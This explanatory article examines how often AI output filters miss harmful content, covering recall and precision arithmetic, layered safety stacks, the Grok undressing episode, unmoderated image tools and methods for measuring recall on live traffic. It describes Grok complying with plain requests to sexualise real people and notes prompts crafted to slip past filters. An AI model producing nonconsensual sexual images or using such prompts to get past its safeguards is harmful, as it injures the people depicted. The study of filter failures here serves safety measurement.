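# How often AI output filters miss harmful content in everyday use

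## Output filters and how their errors are counted

An output filter is a classifier that checks an AI system's text or images before the user sees them and blocks any that appear to break the service's rules. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use these filters because the underlying models sometimes produce forbidden material, such as sexual images of real people or instructions for making a weapon.

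Filters let some harmful items through and block some harmless ones. A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches. Developers often measure recall on an adversarial test set, a collection of prompts written or selected to make a system break its rules. In everyday use, most people ask for what they want without disguising it or trying to defeat a safeguard, so a filter's recall on everyday traffic may differ from its recall on the test set.

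### Where the filter sits

The output filter is one layer of a safety stack, which is everything in a service that can stop a harmful output. A prompt filter usually comes first and checks the user's request, including any uploaded image, before or during generation. The generating model is also a layer, because developers train it to refuse some requests or answer them safely. The output filter then checks what the model has generated. Later, software or staff review logged conversations and can suspend an account, but by then the user has seen the output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement.

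A prompt filter has to predict from the request whether the result will be harmful, whereas an output filter checks the result itself. An innocent request can produce a picture that breaks the rules, which only a check on the picture will stop. The earlier layers determine what reaches the output filter. If the model refuses the blatant requests, the remaining harmful outputs may well be subtler, and the filter's recall on them may be lower.

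Chatbots show text answers word by word as the model generates them. Na (2026) points out in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that a filter scoring only the finished answer acts too late, because the user has already read it. Na's filter, ResponseGuard, rescores the answer at the end of each sentence and stops the answer once the score crosses a set limit.

### The main kinds of filter

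The oldest image filters still in wide use are small neural networks. A typical one is NudeNet, which detects nudity. Its developers trained an image-recognition network only on labelled real-world pictures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested it alongside four classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. A classifier built on CLIP can therefore be simple.

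According to *DiffGuard* (2024), the safety checker that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion stores 17 embeddings, each for one sensitive concept, though Qu and colleagues count 20. The checker computes the cosine similarity between each stored embedding and the embedding of the new image, and it blacks the image out if any similarity exceeds the limit for that concept. The developers released the embeddings without explaining which concepts they represent, so an outsider cannot simply look up what the filter covers.

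Vision-language models take both images and text as input, so an operator can supply a written policy along with the image. In *ShieldGemma 2*, the ShieldGemma Team at Google (2025) trained a model with four billion parameters to answer whether an image violates the policy in its instructions. The score comes from the probability the model assigns to "Yes" relative to "No". Operators can rewrite the policy, but the team tuned the model only for sexual content, violence and dangerous activities.

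Some policy-reading filters generate a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, a text-only model that OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the model acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform it. The report also says the reasoning approach is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content its internal equivalent checks.

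Text guard models are language models adapted to classify requests and responses. Many of them generate a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and evaluators who want a graded score must recover it from the probability of the first word or word fragment, as in *TWGuard* (2026). Others produce scores directly. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text-generating end of a language model with two classification heads, one for requests and one for responses. Each head returns 14 scores, one per category of harm, in a single pass. The model learned its policy in training and takes no policy text as input. Ovalle and colleagues built it for reviewing logs.

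### Four counts and four rates

Whatever the machinery, each item a filter checks ends up in one of four cells.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | catch (true positive, TP) | miss (false negative, FN) |
| Truly harmless | false alarm (false positive, FP) | correct pass (true negative, TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the filter flags
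- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the filter flags
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all items that are harmful

Some papers report the false-negative rate instead of recall, including *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards on reasoning models. Recall is 1 minus the false-negative rate.

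Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter flags, while the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A filter that flags only 1% of harmless items may still be wrong about most of the items it flags if harmful items are rare.

Deciding what is "truly" harmful in the table requires judgement. In *UnsafeBench*, two researchers labelled each image separately and a third reviewed disagreements. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ovalle and colleagues used a panel of language models to label training data and found that it matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Labels can also err in one direction more than the other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes 77% of that filter's apparent misses on public benchmarks to wrong labels, such as obvious hyperbole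 marked as harmful. The developer is assessing its own product, but if the claim is even partly right, those benchmarks understate the filter's recall.

### The threshold

Most filters return a score, and the operator decides how high it must be before the filter flags an item. This cut-off is the threshold. Lowering it raises recall and false alarms together, so a recall figure without the matching false-alarm rate is only half a result. (A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%.)

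In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that flagging 10% of harmless queries would spoil a service for millions of people, and that real deployments often need a false-alarm rate below 1%. The case study in *TWGuard* also found that false alarms in the field hurt users' experience and raised maintenance costs. A threshold chosen on test data may produce a different false-alarm rate in use. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and to set their own using a labelled sample of their conversations.

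### A million outputs

Suppose a service generates 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful (a prevalence of 0.1%). Its output filter has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

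The filter catches 900 harmful outputs and misses 100. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, meaning that roughly eleven of every twelve blocked outputs are harmless. Precision is this low even when the filter works as intended, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, and a 1% false-alarm rate therefore produces far more false alarms than correct detections. For half of the blocked outputs to be harmful at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

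In general, with prevalence p, recall R and false-alarm rate F:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Precision therefore depends on both the filter and the mix of items it screens, so a figure from a test set does not apply to a stream with a different mix. In the ShieldGemma Team's internal test sets, between 32% and 67% of the images were harmful, depending on the policy. On the set for sexual images, where 39% were harmful, the team measured 87.6% precision and 89.7% recall, which together imply a false-alarm rate of about 8%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same in a stream with one harmful image in a thousand, precision would drop to about 1%.

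The formula for recall does not include prevalence, but the number of misses depends on it and equals the number of outputs times p(1 − R). If 10,000 of the million outputs had been harmful, the same filter would have missed 1,000. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies this reasoning to models' refusals. For each kind of harmful request, it multiplies the share that a model failed to refuse by how common that kind was in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Refusal rates for sexual and violent content were comparable, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times higher because people ask for it far more often.

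### Why good summary scores can hide poor recall

Developers often summarize a filter's performance in one number, usually F1 or AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Because precision depends on the share of outputs that are harmful, F1 does too. The filter in the example has an F1 of about 15% on the million outputs. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would score about 94%.

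A useless filter can get a high F1 score if nearly all the items in the test set are harmful. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) used a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the texts were labelled "crime". They calculated that a classifier that flagged every text as crime, and never flagged any other category, would reach an F1 of 0.910 when the counts for all categories were pooled.

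F1 also describes a filter at a single threshold, and different filters reach their F1 scores at different false-alarm rates. Ovalle and colleagues compared models first at their default settings and then with each one limited to flagging 5% of harmless items. On responses, the general-purpose model GLM-5.3-Flash had an F1 of 81.3%, compared with 89.0% for Iris Content Guard. At the 5% limit, GLM caught 48.3% of harmful responses and Iris caught 93.2%. The size of Iris's lead deserves some caution because the benchmark and policy came from its own developers, which gave it an advantage. But GLM's low recall at the limit fits what other researchers have found for models that reason before giving a verdict.

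AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. But it averages over every false-alarm rate, including rates such as 30% or 60% that no service would accept. Chegini and colleagues tested the language model Qwen2.5-32B on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot. Its AUROC was about 0.97 whether or not the model reasoned first. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the model caught 52% of the harmful queries without reasoning and 38% with it.

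The same researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, as a reasoning guard. At its default threshold, it averaged 76.9% recall over nine safety tests, with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its recall fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without the reasoning step. Chegini and colleagues attributed the drop to reasoning, which pushed the guard's scores towards 0 or 1 even when its verdicts were wrong. Many harmless items therefore scored as high as harmful ones, and no threshold could separate them. Na found the same pattern in a guard for images and text, where 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

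Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warned of a related problem in bioinformatics, where the items of interest are also rare. They recommended plotting precision against recall. The area under that curve, AUPRC, does fall when there are many false alarms, but it is still an average over thresholds. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the free moderation model's AUPRC for each category of text, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer cannot work out from those figures what share of harmful text the model's yes-or-no flag will catch.

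### The argument for layers

The usual answer to the 100 misses in the example is another filter. If a second one caught 90 of them, only ten joint misses would remain, a joint miss being a harmful item that every layer lets through. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 counts recall in this way, crediting the stack with every harmful image that either the prompt layer or the image layer catches. As a case for relying on layered defences in ordinary use, the argument has three premises:

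1. Measured recall holds in everyday use. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful items in a test set also catches about 90% of the harmful outputs that ordinary requests produce.
2. Different filters miss different things, so that an output which slips past one layer still has a good chance of being stopped by the next.
3. The costs of adding filters are bearable. Each new layer brings false alarms, delay and computing expense, and the service and its users can live with the total.

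## What everyday, non-adversarial use includes

To test the first premise, that measured recall holds in everyday use, one has to decide which requests count as everyday. Harmful outputs arise in three ways:

- Accidental: a user makes a harmless request and the system generates something harmful anyway. Someone asks for a fashion sketch and gets a nude.
- Plain: a user openly asks for forbidden material, such as a topless version of a colleague's photo.
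- Disguised: a user hides the aim behind code words or a cover story, or keeps rewording the request until something slips through.

Everyday use includes harmful content that users get by accident and harmful content they request openly. It excludes disguised requests, which are adversarial, so the adversarial test results that OpenAI publishes for its image filters are not enough on their own to show how often filters miss harmful content in everyday use.

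Everyday, non-adversarial use includes harmful requests if the user states them plainly. A man who asks a chatbot to undress his ex-girlfriend is behaving badly, but his request is non-adversarial if he simply types what he wants. Cases are harder to classify after a refusal. A user who repeats the same words is still asking plainly, but one who replaces "naked" with a euphemism has started trying to get around the safeguard, even if the new message would look innocent on its own.

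### Why one recall figure for both cases is hard to interpret

Suppose an output filter catches 95% of the harmful outputs that follow plain requests and 60% of the accidental ones. Service A and service B both run it, but B's model refuses many more of the plain requests, so fewer harmful outputs reach the filter. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs from plain requests | 900 | 100 |
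| Accidental harmful outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 855 + 60 = 915 | 95 + 60 = 155 |
| Missed | 85 | 45 |
| Pooled recall | 91.5% | 77.5% |

B's pooled recall is 14 points lower, even though the filter is identical and B's users see about half as many harmful outputs. If w is the share of harmful outputs that come from plain requests, pooled recall is w × (recall on plain cases) + (1 − w) × (recall on accidental cases). Pooled recall therefore changes whenever w changes, unless the two recalls are equal.

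Pooling causes a second problem when the figure describes a whole safety stack. A prompt filter can stop plain requests for harmful content, but it can't catch harmful output that a harmless request produces by accident. A stack could therefore reach a high pooled recall mostly through its prompt filter and still let through many accidental outputs.

The harm in an edited photo may not be visible in the picture. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be a holiday photo, or somebody may have made it by altering a clothed photo of a stranger without asking her. An output filter that receives only the finished image cannot distinguish the two cases, and whoever labels the test data has to decide whether passing the image was a miss.

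### What counts as a miss

A harmful output that reaches a user counts as a miss, and lowers recall, only if a filter was running and its operator meant it to block that kind of content. In other cases, the operator may have set the filter to allow the content or may not have installed one.

Misses alone do not give a recall figure either, and outsiders who collect published images never see the harmful outputs that a filter caught.

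### Grok on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began flooding Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with requests to undress people in photos. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its X account.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. The images were collected without filtering by content. A small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labelled them, and Bouchaud checked 100 by hand. In 53% of the images, someone wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

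Other counts from the same weeks differ, partly because they measure different things. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The Times ran 525,000 of them through one model that detected women and another that classified images as sexual or not, and reporters reviewed a selection. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65% were sexualised, but it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

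Most of these requests to Grok look non-adversarial. The ones Bouchaud quotes are blunt instructions to put someone in a bikini or fishnet clothing, and Grok complied. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief on the same data, states that users did not need to circumvent the system. Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" for lapses, as Huo reported for NPR, and several people did break Grok's image moderation after he challenged users to try.

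Grok's images of adults in bikinis reveal little about filter recall, because the most likely explanation is that xAI allowed them. In mid-January, X announced that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to DW. X presented this as a new restriction, which would be odd if an existing filter was already meant to block such images and had been missing them.

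AI Forensics counted the share of images showing minimal attire and found that it had already fallen below 10% on 13–14 January, which it interpreted as a sign of new safeguards. X had also restricted image generation to paying subscribers a few days earlier, so some of the drop may be due to the change in who could make requests.

Images of children are harder to explain as a permitted use, since X says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. Someone appeared to be 18 or younger in 2% of the images, and Bouchaud found that 30 of these showed girls or young women in minimal attire. A filter may have missed them, or no filter may have checked for them. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, and cites a legal complaint alleging that the company lacked "industry-standard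 guardrails". That allegation does not establish which filters were running. The European Commission's investigation, still open in December 2026, could reveal more.

The 53% figure is the share of *posted* images that showed minimal attire. Images that a filter blocked would be missing from the sample, so 53% would not be the filter's miss rate even if it had scored every image.

### The Reuters tests

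Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. In two rounds in January 2026, they asked it for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. In the second round, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. With batches this small, chance alone could plausibly produce the gap.

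The reporters invented the scenarios but stated their requests plainly. They asked for the image and volunteered that the subject had not consented, an unusually incriminating detail that makes a request easier to recognise as harmful. Because they chose these requests deliberately, 82% is not an estimate of how often Grok complied with its ordinary users.

This result again suggests that content got through more because the operator allowed it than because a filter missed it. Conger and colleagues noted that X's January restrictions applied to Grok's public account but not to its app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Reuters likewise found that the chatbot continued to comply with requests even though the flood of content on the public account had subsided. Because the operator had left these uses unrestricted, the outputs do not count as failures of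 recall.

It is difficult to tell which safety layer caused each refusal. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven replies. In other cases it did not respond, returned a generic error or produced pictures of different, apparently AI-generated people. A generic error could mean that an output filter blocked a finished image, a prompt filter stopped the request, or something crashed.

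OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts, typically with a warning about consent. These refusals show that safeguards can stop such requests, but they do not test output filters, because the three systems apparently generated no images to check.

### Image tools without filters

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models. It also hosts "Spaces", small web apps that let anyone run a model in a browser. Its content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, but each Space's creator decides what checks to build in.

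Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of those that output images or video, which included several kinds of tools, not only photo editors. Only 3% showed evidence of output moderation, typically Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and none checked prompts or uploaded images. Because the model read the Spaces' own code, it could have missed filtering by an outside service that a Space called.

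The researchers also gave nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces a single plain request, to make the person in an AI-generated photo topless. Seven complied. The test involved no filter, so the result can't measure filter recall.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people ask for. The Spaces logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions. Google's Gemma 4 model classified them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The model labelled 73% as sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor. The non-sexual requests were mundane jobs such as removing a background.

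Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. The figure could also be too high. The researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so a few persistent people may have sent many of the requests. Every user received an error, which may have led some to reword their requests and try again, and removing duplicates would not necessarily remove the reworded ones. People turned away by mainstream services may also seek out free tools like these. The figure describes demand at a few unmoderated editors. It is not a rate of harmful outputs, because the Spaces generated nothing.

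*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) describes how face-swap phone apps let people without technical skill turn a clothed photo into a sexually explicit one.

### Harmful outputs that nobody asked for

Accidental outputs are a cleaner test of an output filter because the request gives the earlier layers little to act on. Several of the documented examples are mixed cases.

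The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a reporter's test of Grok's new video tool that August. The reporter asked for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival, chose one in which she wore a skirt and top, and turned it into a video using the "spicy" preset. In the video, Swift tore off her clothes and danced in a thong. The written prompt was harmless and never mentioned nudity, but choosing "spicy" is still a request for something suggestive, so the result was neither fully accidental nor plainly requested.

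xAI had built the preset to make suggestive videos, and nudity as such was evidently allowed. Real people were another matter. The company's policy banned pornographic depictions of them, and Musk later said the adult setting should allow upper-body nudity only for imaginary adults, according to The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted*. Some safeguards were working. Direct requests for nude pictures produced blank squares, and the video tool would not animate children inappropriately. What the test cannot show is whether any filter checked the video for a real person's likeness. If one did, this was a miss.

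Researchers have found clearer examples of innocent prompts producing harmful output in open image generators. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) is one of several works to use short prompts that consist of a country's name followed by "body", which it describes as linguistically benign but known to reliably produce nude or otherwise unsuitable images. *ART* (2024) used a language model to write safe-looking prompts that made several versions of Stable Diffusion generate harmful pictures. One of those versions, 2.1, still produced sexual images although its developers had filtered such material out of the training data. These prompts show that accidental harmful outputs happen, but their failure rates don't carry over to everyday traffic, because *ART* searched for prompts that would fail.

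Removing unsafe images from a model's training data reduces unsafe outputs but doesn't eliminate them, so output filters still have harmful images to catch. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, then ran four safety classifiers on 10,000 outputs from each model. Even after they removed every training image that any of four judges had flagged, 13.6% of outputs were unsafe. With real training images instead of synthetic ones, the figure was 23.1%. These rates depend on the prompts and classifiers as well as the model, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for commercial services.

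Everyday use includes common mistakes, such as forgetting to attach a file. In June 2026 people discovered that ChatGPT and Gemini would invent a picture when asked to "restore" a photo that nobody had attached. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reported disturbing results from both. An unsettling picture may still be within a service's rules, in which case the filter should pass it.

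The BBC reported that month that ChatGPT had created gruesome and sometimes sexualised images from a prompt that named no subject. OpenAI said it had several layers of protection, so all of them may have missed these images. The BBC also reported that security researchers could still get concerning results by altering the prompt after OpenAI added safeguards, though altering prompts to get past safeguards is close to adversarial testing.

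### How common harmful content is in ordinary use

Two public collections of chatbot conversations give a rough idea of prevalence in text. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to OpenAI's chatbots in return for permission to record the conversations. They ran two classifiers over about a million of them:

| Share of messages flagged | Users' messages | Chatbot's replies |
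|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| Both | 3.73% | 2.50% |
| Either | 10.46% | 6.58% |

Replies matter most for an output filter. The two classifiers agreed on fewer than half of the replies that either one flagged, so an estimate from either depends heavily on its definition of harm.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 language models, gathered from a public demonstration site and a site for comparing chatbots. OpenAI's moderation model flagged about 5% of the conversations. A conversation can contain many replies and counts as flagged if any one message is flagged, so this figure is not the percentage of replies flagged.

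Both collections may overstate the rate for a mainstream product. People could use WildChat's service without an account, which probably attracted some who wanted privacy for sexual role-play. Neither collection separates plain requests from disguised ones.

AI companies tend to report much smaller numbers, for narrower categories. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) put romantic or sexual role-play at under 0.1% of conversations. Claude itself classified the conversations, using Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in bulk. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage such role-play, which presumably keeps the number down. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from internal analysis that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That figure does not measure how often ChatGPT responded harmfully.

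A classifier's errors also distort any prevalence estimate it produces. If it flags a share q of all items, and its recall is R and its false-alarm rate F, then

q = pR + (1 − p)F, so p = (q − F) / (R − F)

where p is the true prevalence. Take the 5.18% of WildChat replies that OpenAI's model flagged, and assume a recall of 90%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true prevalence would be 4.7%. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, it would be 1.4%. The correction needs the classifier's recall on this very traffic, which is the quantity in dispute.

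Images have no comparable baseline. The Grok samples come from a craze on one social network, and the Hugging Face requests come from a few unmoderated image editors.

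## Measuring recall on live traffic

A company can measure its filter's precision on real traffic in an afternoon by having reviewers judge a random sample of flagged outputs and count the harmful ones. In the running example of a million outputs, 900 of the 10,890 flagged outputs were harmful. A sample of 1,000 flagged outputs would contain about 83 harmful ones, which puts precision between 6.6% and 10%.

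Recall is much harder to measure, because the misses are among the 989,110 outputs that the filter passed. Only 100 of those outputs, about one in 9,900, are misses, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The company would learn very little from finding none, since that result is consistent with any recall from about 23% to 100%.

### Verification bias

Suppose the company reviews everything the filter flagged and also investigates complaints from users, which turn up five misses. It now knows of 905 harmful outputs. The filter caught 900 of them, so its recall appears to be 99.4%, when it is really 90%.

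Verification bias arises when the filter's own verdict influences which items people check. The checked items then overrepresent the filter's catches relative to its misses, so recall looks too high. The term comes from medicine, where doctors often order the definitive test only for patients who screened positive, so the cases that screening missed never enter the count.

User complaints correct the bias only a little, because a user who openly asked for a forbidden picture and got it has no reason to report it. Someone who asks for a fashion sketch and gets a nude may do so.

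Test sets can have the same bias. If a developer builds one from items that an older filter flagged and reviewers confirmed, it will lack whatever the older filter missed, and a new filter that misses the same things will score well on it. A set of realistic scenarios, such as the one in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), doesn't have to depend on old flags, but someone still has to choose the scenarios.

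### Sampling the outputs that the filter passed

The most direct remedy is to look for misses in a random sample of the passed outputs. Lawyers do this in large court cases, where software sorts millions of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones and somebody has to check what it discarded. They call the check an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the discard pile is the elusion rate. Applied to an output filter, it goes like this:

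1. Review the flagged outputs, or a random sample of them, to estimate the number of catches.
2. Draw a random sample of the passed outputs, giving each the same chance of selection.
3. Have reviewers label the sample without seeing the filter's scores.
4. Multiply the share they find harmful by the size of the whole passed pile. The result is the estimated number of misses.
5. Divide the catches by the catches plus the estimated misses.

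In the example, labelling 100,000 passed outputs would turn up about ten misses, too few for a precise estimate. If ten were found, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count would run from about 4.8 to 18.4, equivalent to between 47 and 182 misses among all passed outputs. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. At ten seconds per label, the work would take about 280 hours. Narrowing the recall range to three percentage points either way would require roughly 250,000 labels.

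An elusion rate on its own can make a bad filter look good. The rate here is 0.01%, so the company could truthfully announce that 99.99% of the outputs its filter passes are harmless. If the filter had caught only 100 of the 1,000 harmful outputs instead of 900, the company could still announce 99.91%.

The method assumes that the company keeps its outputs and may show them to reviewers, which privacy promises can rule out. It also assumes that the reviewers label outputs correctly, which matters a great deal when harm is this rare.

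### What reviewers' mistakes do to the estimate

Suppose the reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless outputs harmful. In the sample of 100,000, they would mark about 100 harmless outputs as misses, on top of the ten real ones. Scaled up, those 110 apparent misses become about 1,090, and estimated recall falls from 90% to about 45%.

An error rate of 0.1% would be very good for this kind of work, given that UnsafeBench's trained annotators reached only moderate agreement. If the company knew the rate exactly, it could subtract the expected mistakes. But if its figure for the rate were off by 0.01 percentage points, the estimate would shift by 99 misses, nearly as many as really exist.

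A better fix is to have senior reviewers recheck the 110 outputs marked harmful, which takes little extra work. This should remove careless mistakes, but it won't settle borderline cases, where the second reviewer may read the policy the same way the first did.

Reviewers also overlook harmful outputs. If they overlook a fifth of those the filter caught and a fifth of those it missed, the recall estimate is still 90%, because 720 / (720 + 80) = 90%. But the outputs the filter missed may be subtler, and so harder for reviewers to spot too. Reviewers who recognised every harmful output the filter caught but only half of those it missed would estimate recall at about 95%.

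### Sampling by score

A company can label fewer outputs by using the filter's scores to choose which ones to check. Outputs that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be misses than those that scored near zero, so it makes sense to check more of them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 19,110 of the passed outputs scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses, while the other 970,000 contain 20. The company labels all 19,110 and a random 19,600 of the rest. Because it labels only one in 49.5 of the rest, it counts each miss found there 49.5 times. From about 38,700 labels, the company can estimate the total number of misses with a standard error of about 31, roughly the same as it would get from 100,000 labels drawn at random.

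The low-scoring group is the weak point of the recall estimate. The 19,600 outputs have a two-in-three chance of containing none of the group's 20 misses, which would put the estimate at 92%. If they contain one, the estimate drops to 87%.

The saving also depends on the scores being informative. If the misses were spread evenly over all the passed outputs, this design would have a standard error of about 70 misses, compared with about 50 for a simple random sample of the same size. Some filters, such as the guard that Na tested, score nearly everything at zero or one, so almost no outputs fall just below the threshold.

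However the company divides its labels, every output the filter passes must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for review. Reviewing only the near misses takes little labeling and finds many errors, but it misses the harmful outputs that the filter scored as clearly safe. Weighting can't correct for this, because those outputs never enter the sample.

### A second detector as the reference

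A company can run a stronger, slower classifier over its traffic and treat that classifier's flags as the truth, instead of paying people to read 100,000 outputs. The ordinary filter's relative recall is the share of those flagged outputs that it also flags. Absolute recall, which is what "recall" usually means, is the share of all harmful outputs that the filter flags, including those the stronger classifier missed.

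*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports recall for a system in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assesses the safety of its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking for this assessment. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is at issue, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones.

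Self-assessment runs after the response to monitor misuse, so it isn't an output filter. A conversation can also count as potentially harmful even if Claude refused. The 78% figure still illustrates how hard relative recall is to interpret.

The filter in the earlier example catches 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs. If a reference classifier catches 800 of the same 1,000 and the two make their mistakes independently, the filter will have caught 720 of those 800. Its relative recall will be 90%, the same as its absolute recall. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, the filter might have caught 780 of the 800. Its relative recall would then be 97.5%, although it still misses 100 harmful outputs.

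False alarms in the reference, by contrast, lower relative recall. Suppose the mistakes are independent, but the reference also flags 1,000 harmless outputs, of which the filter flags 50. Relative recall is then 770 / 1,800, or 43%, because the filter's correct decisions to pass the other 950 count as misses. Some of the 22% of conversations that self-assessment did not flag may be harmless ones that the reference flagged by mistake. The higher figure for high-priority conversations is consistent with this, but also with serious cases being easier to detect.

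Zhang and colleagues also write that, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Relative recall does not count anything a detector finds that the reference missed.

### Finding misses that nobody was looking for

Random sampling finds common kinds of missed content before rare ones, and a reference classifier finds only what it can recognise. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, instead grouped similar conversations. Claude summarised each conversation, and software grouped the summaries by the similarity of their embeddings. Claude then described each group, leaving out private details, and analysts could browse the descriptions without reading individual users' conversations.

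To look for misses, Anthropic compared how concerning each group of conversations appeared with how often the company's existing safety classifiers had flagged them. A group that looked concerning but had few flags suggested misses. Some of these involved translation, where the classifiers were less consistent at detecting harmful content in the text Claude was translating. The comparison also revealed false alarms, including fights in Dungeons & Dragons that the classifiers had flagged as real violence. It also uncovered a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, in which no single conversation looked like a violation.

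Clio did not produce a recall figure. Claude judged which groups were concerning, so it could have missed kinds of harm it doesn't recognize, and Clio hid very small groups to protect privacy. Clio is useful for measurement because it helps reviewers choose where to look. If a group of 5,000 conversations is 2% harmful, labelling 1,000 of them will find about 20 misses, whereas labelling 1,000 randomly chosen passed outputs in the running example would probably find none.

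### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images, and offered it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with it, a short document that sets out the classifier's purpose, performance and limitations. The card covers both an offline evaluation, on a fixed set of labelled images, and an online one, on live traffic.

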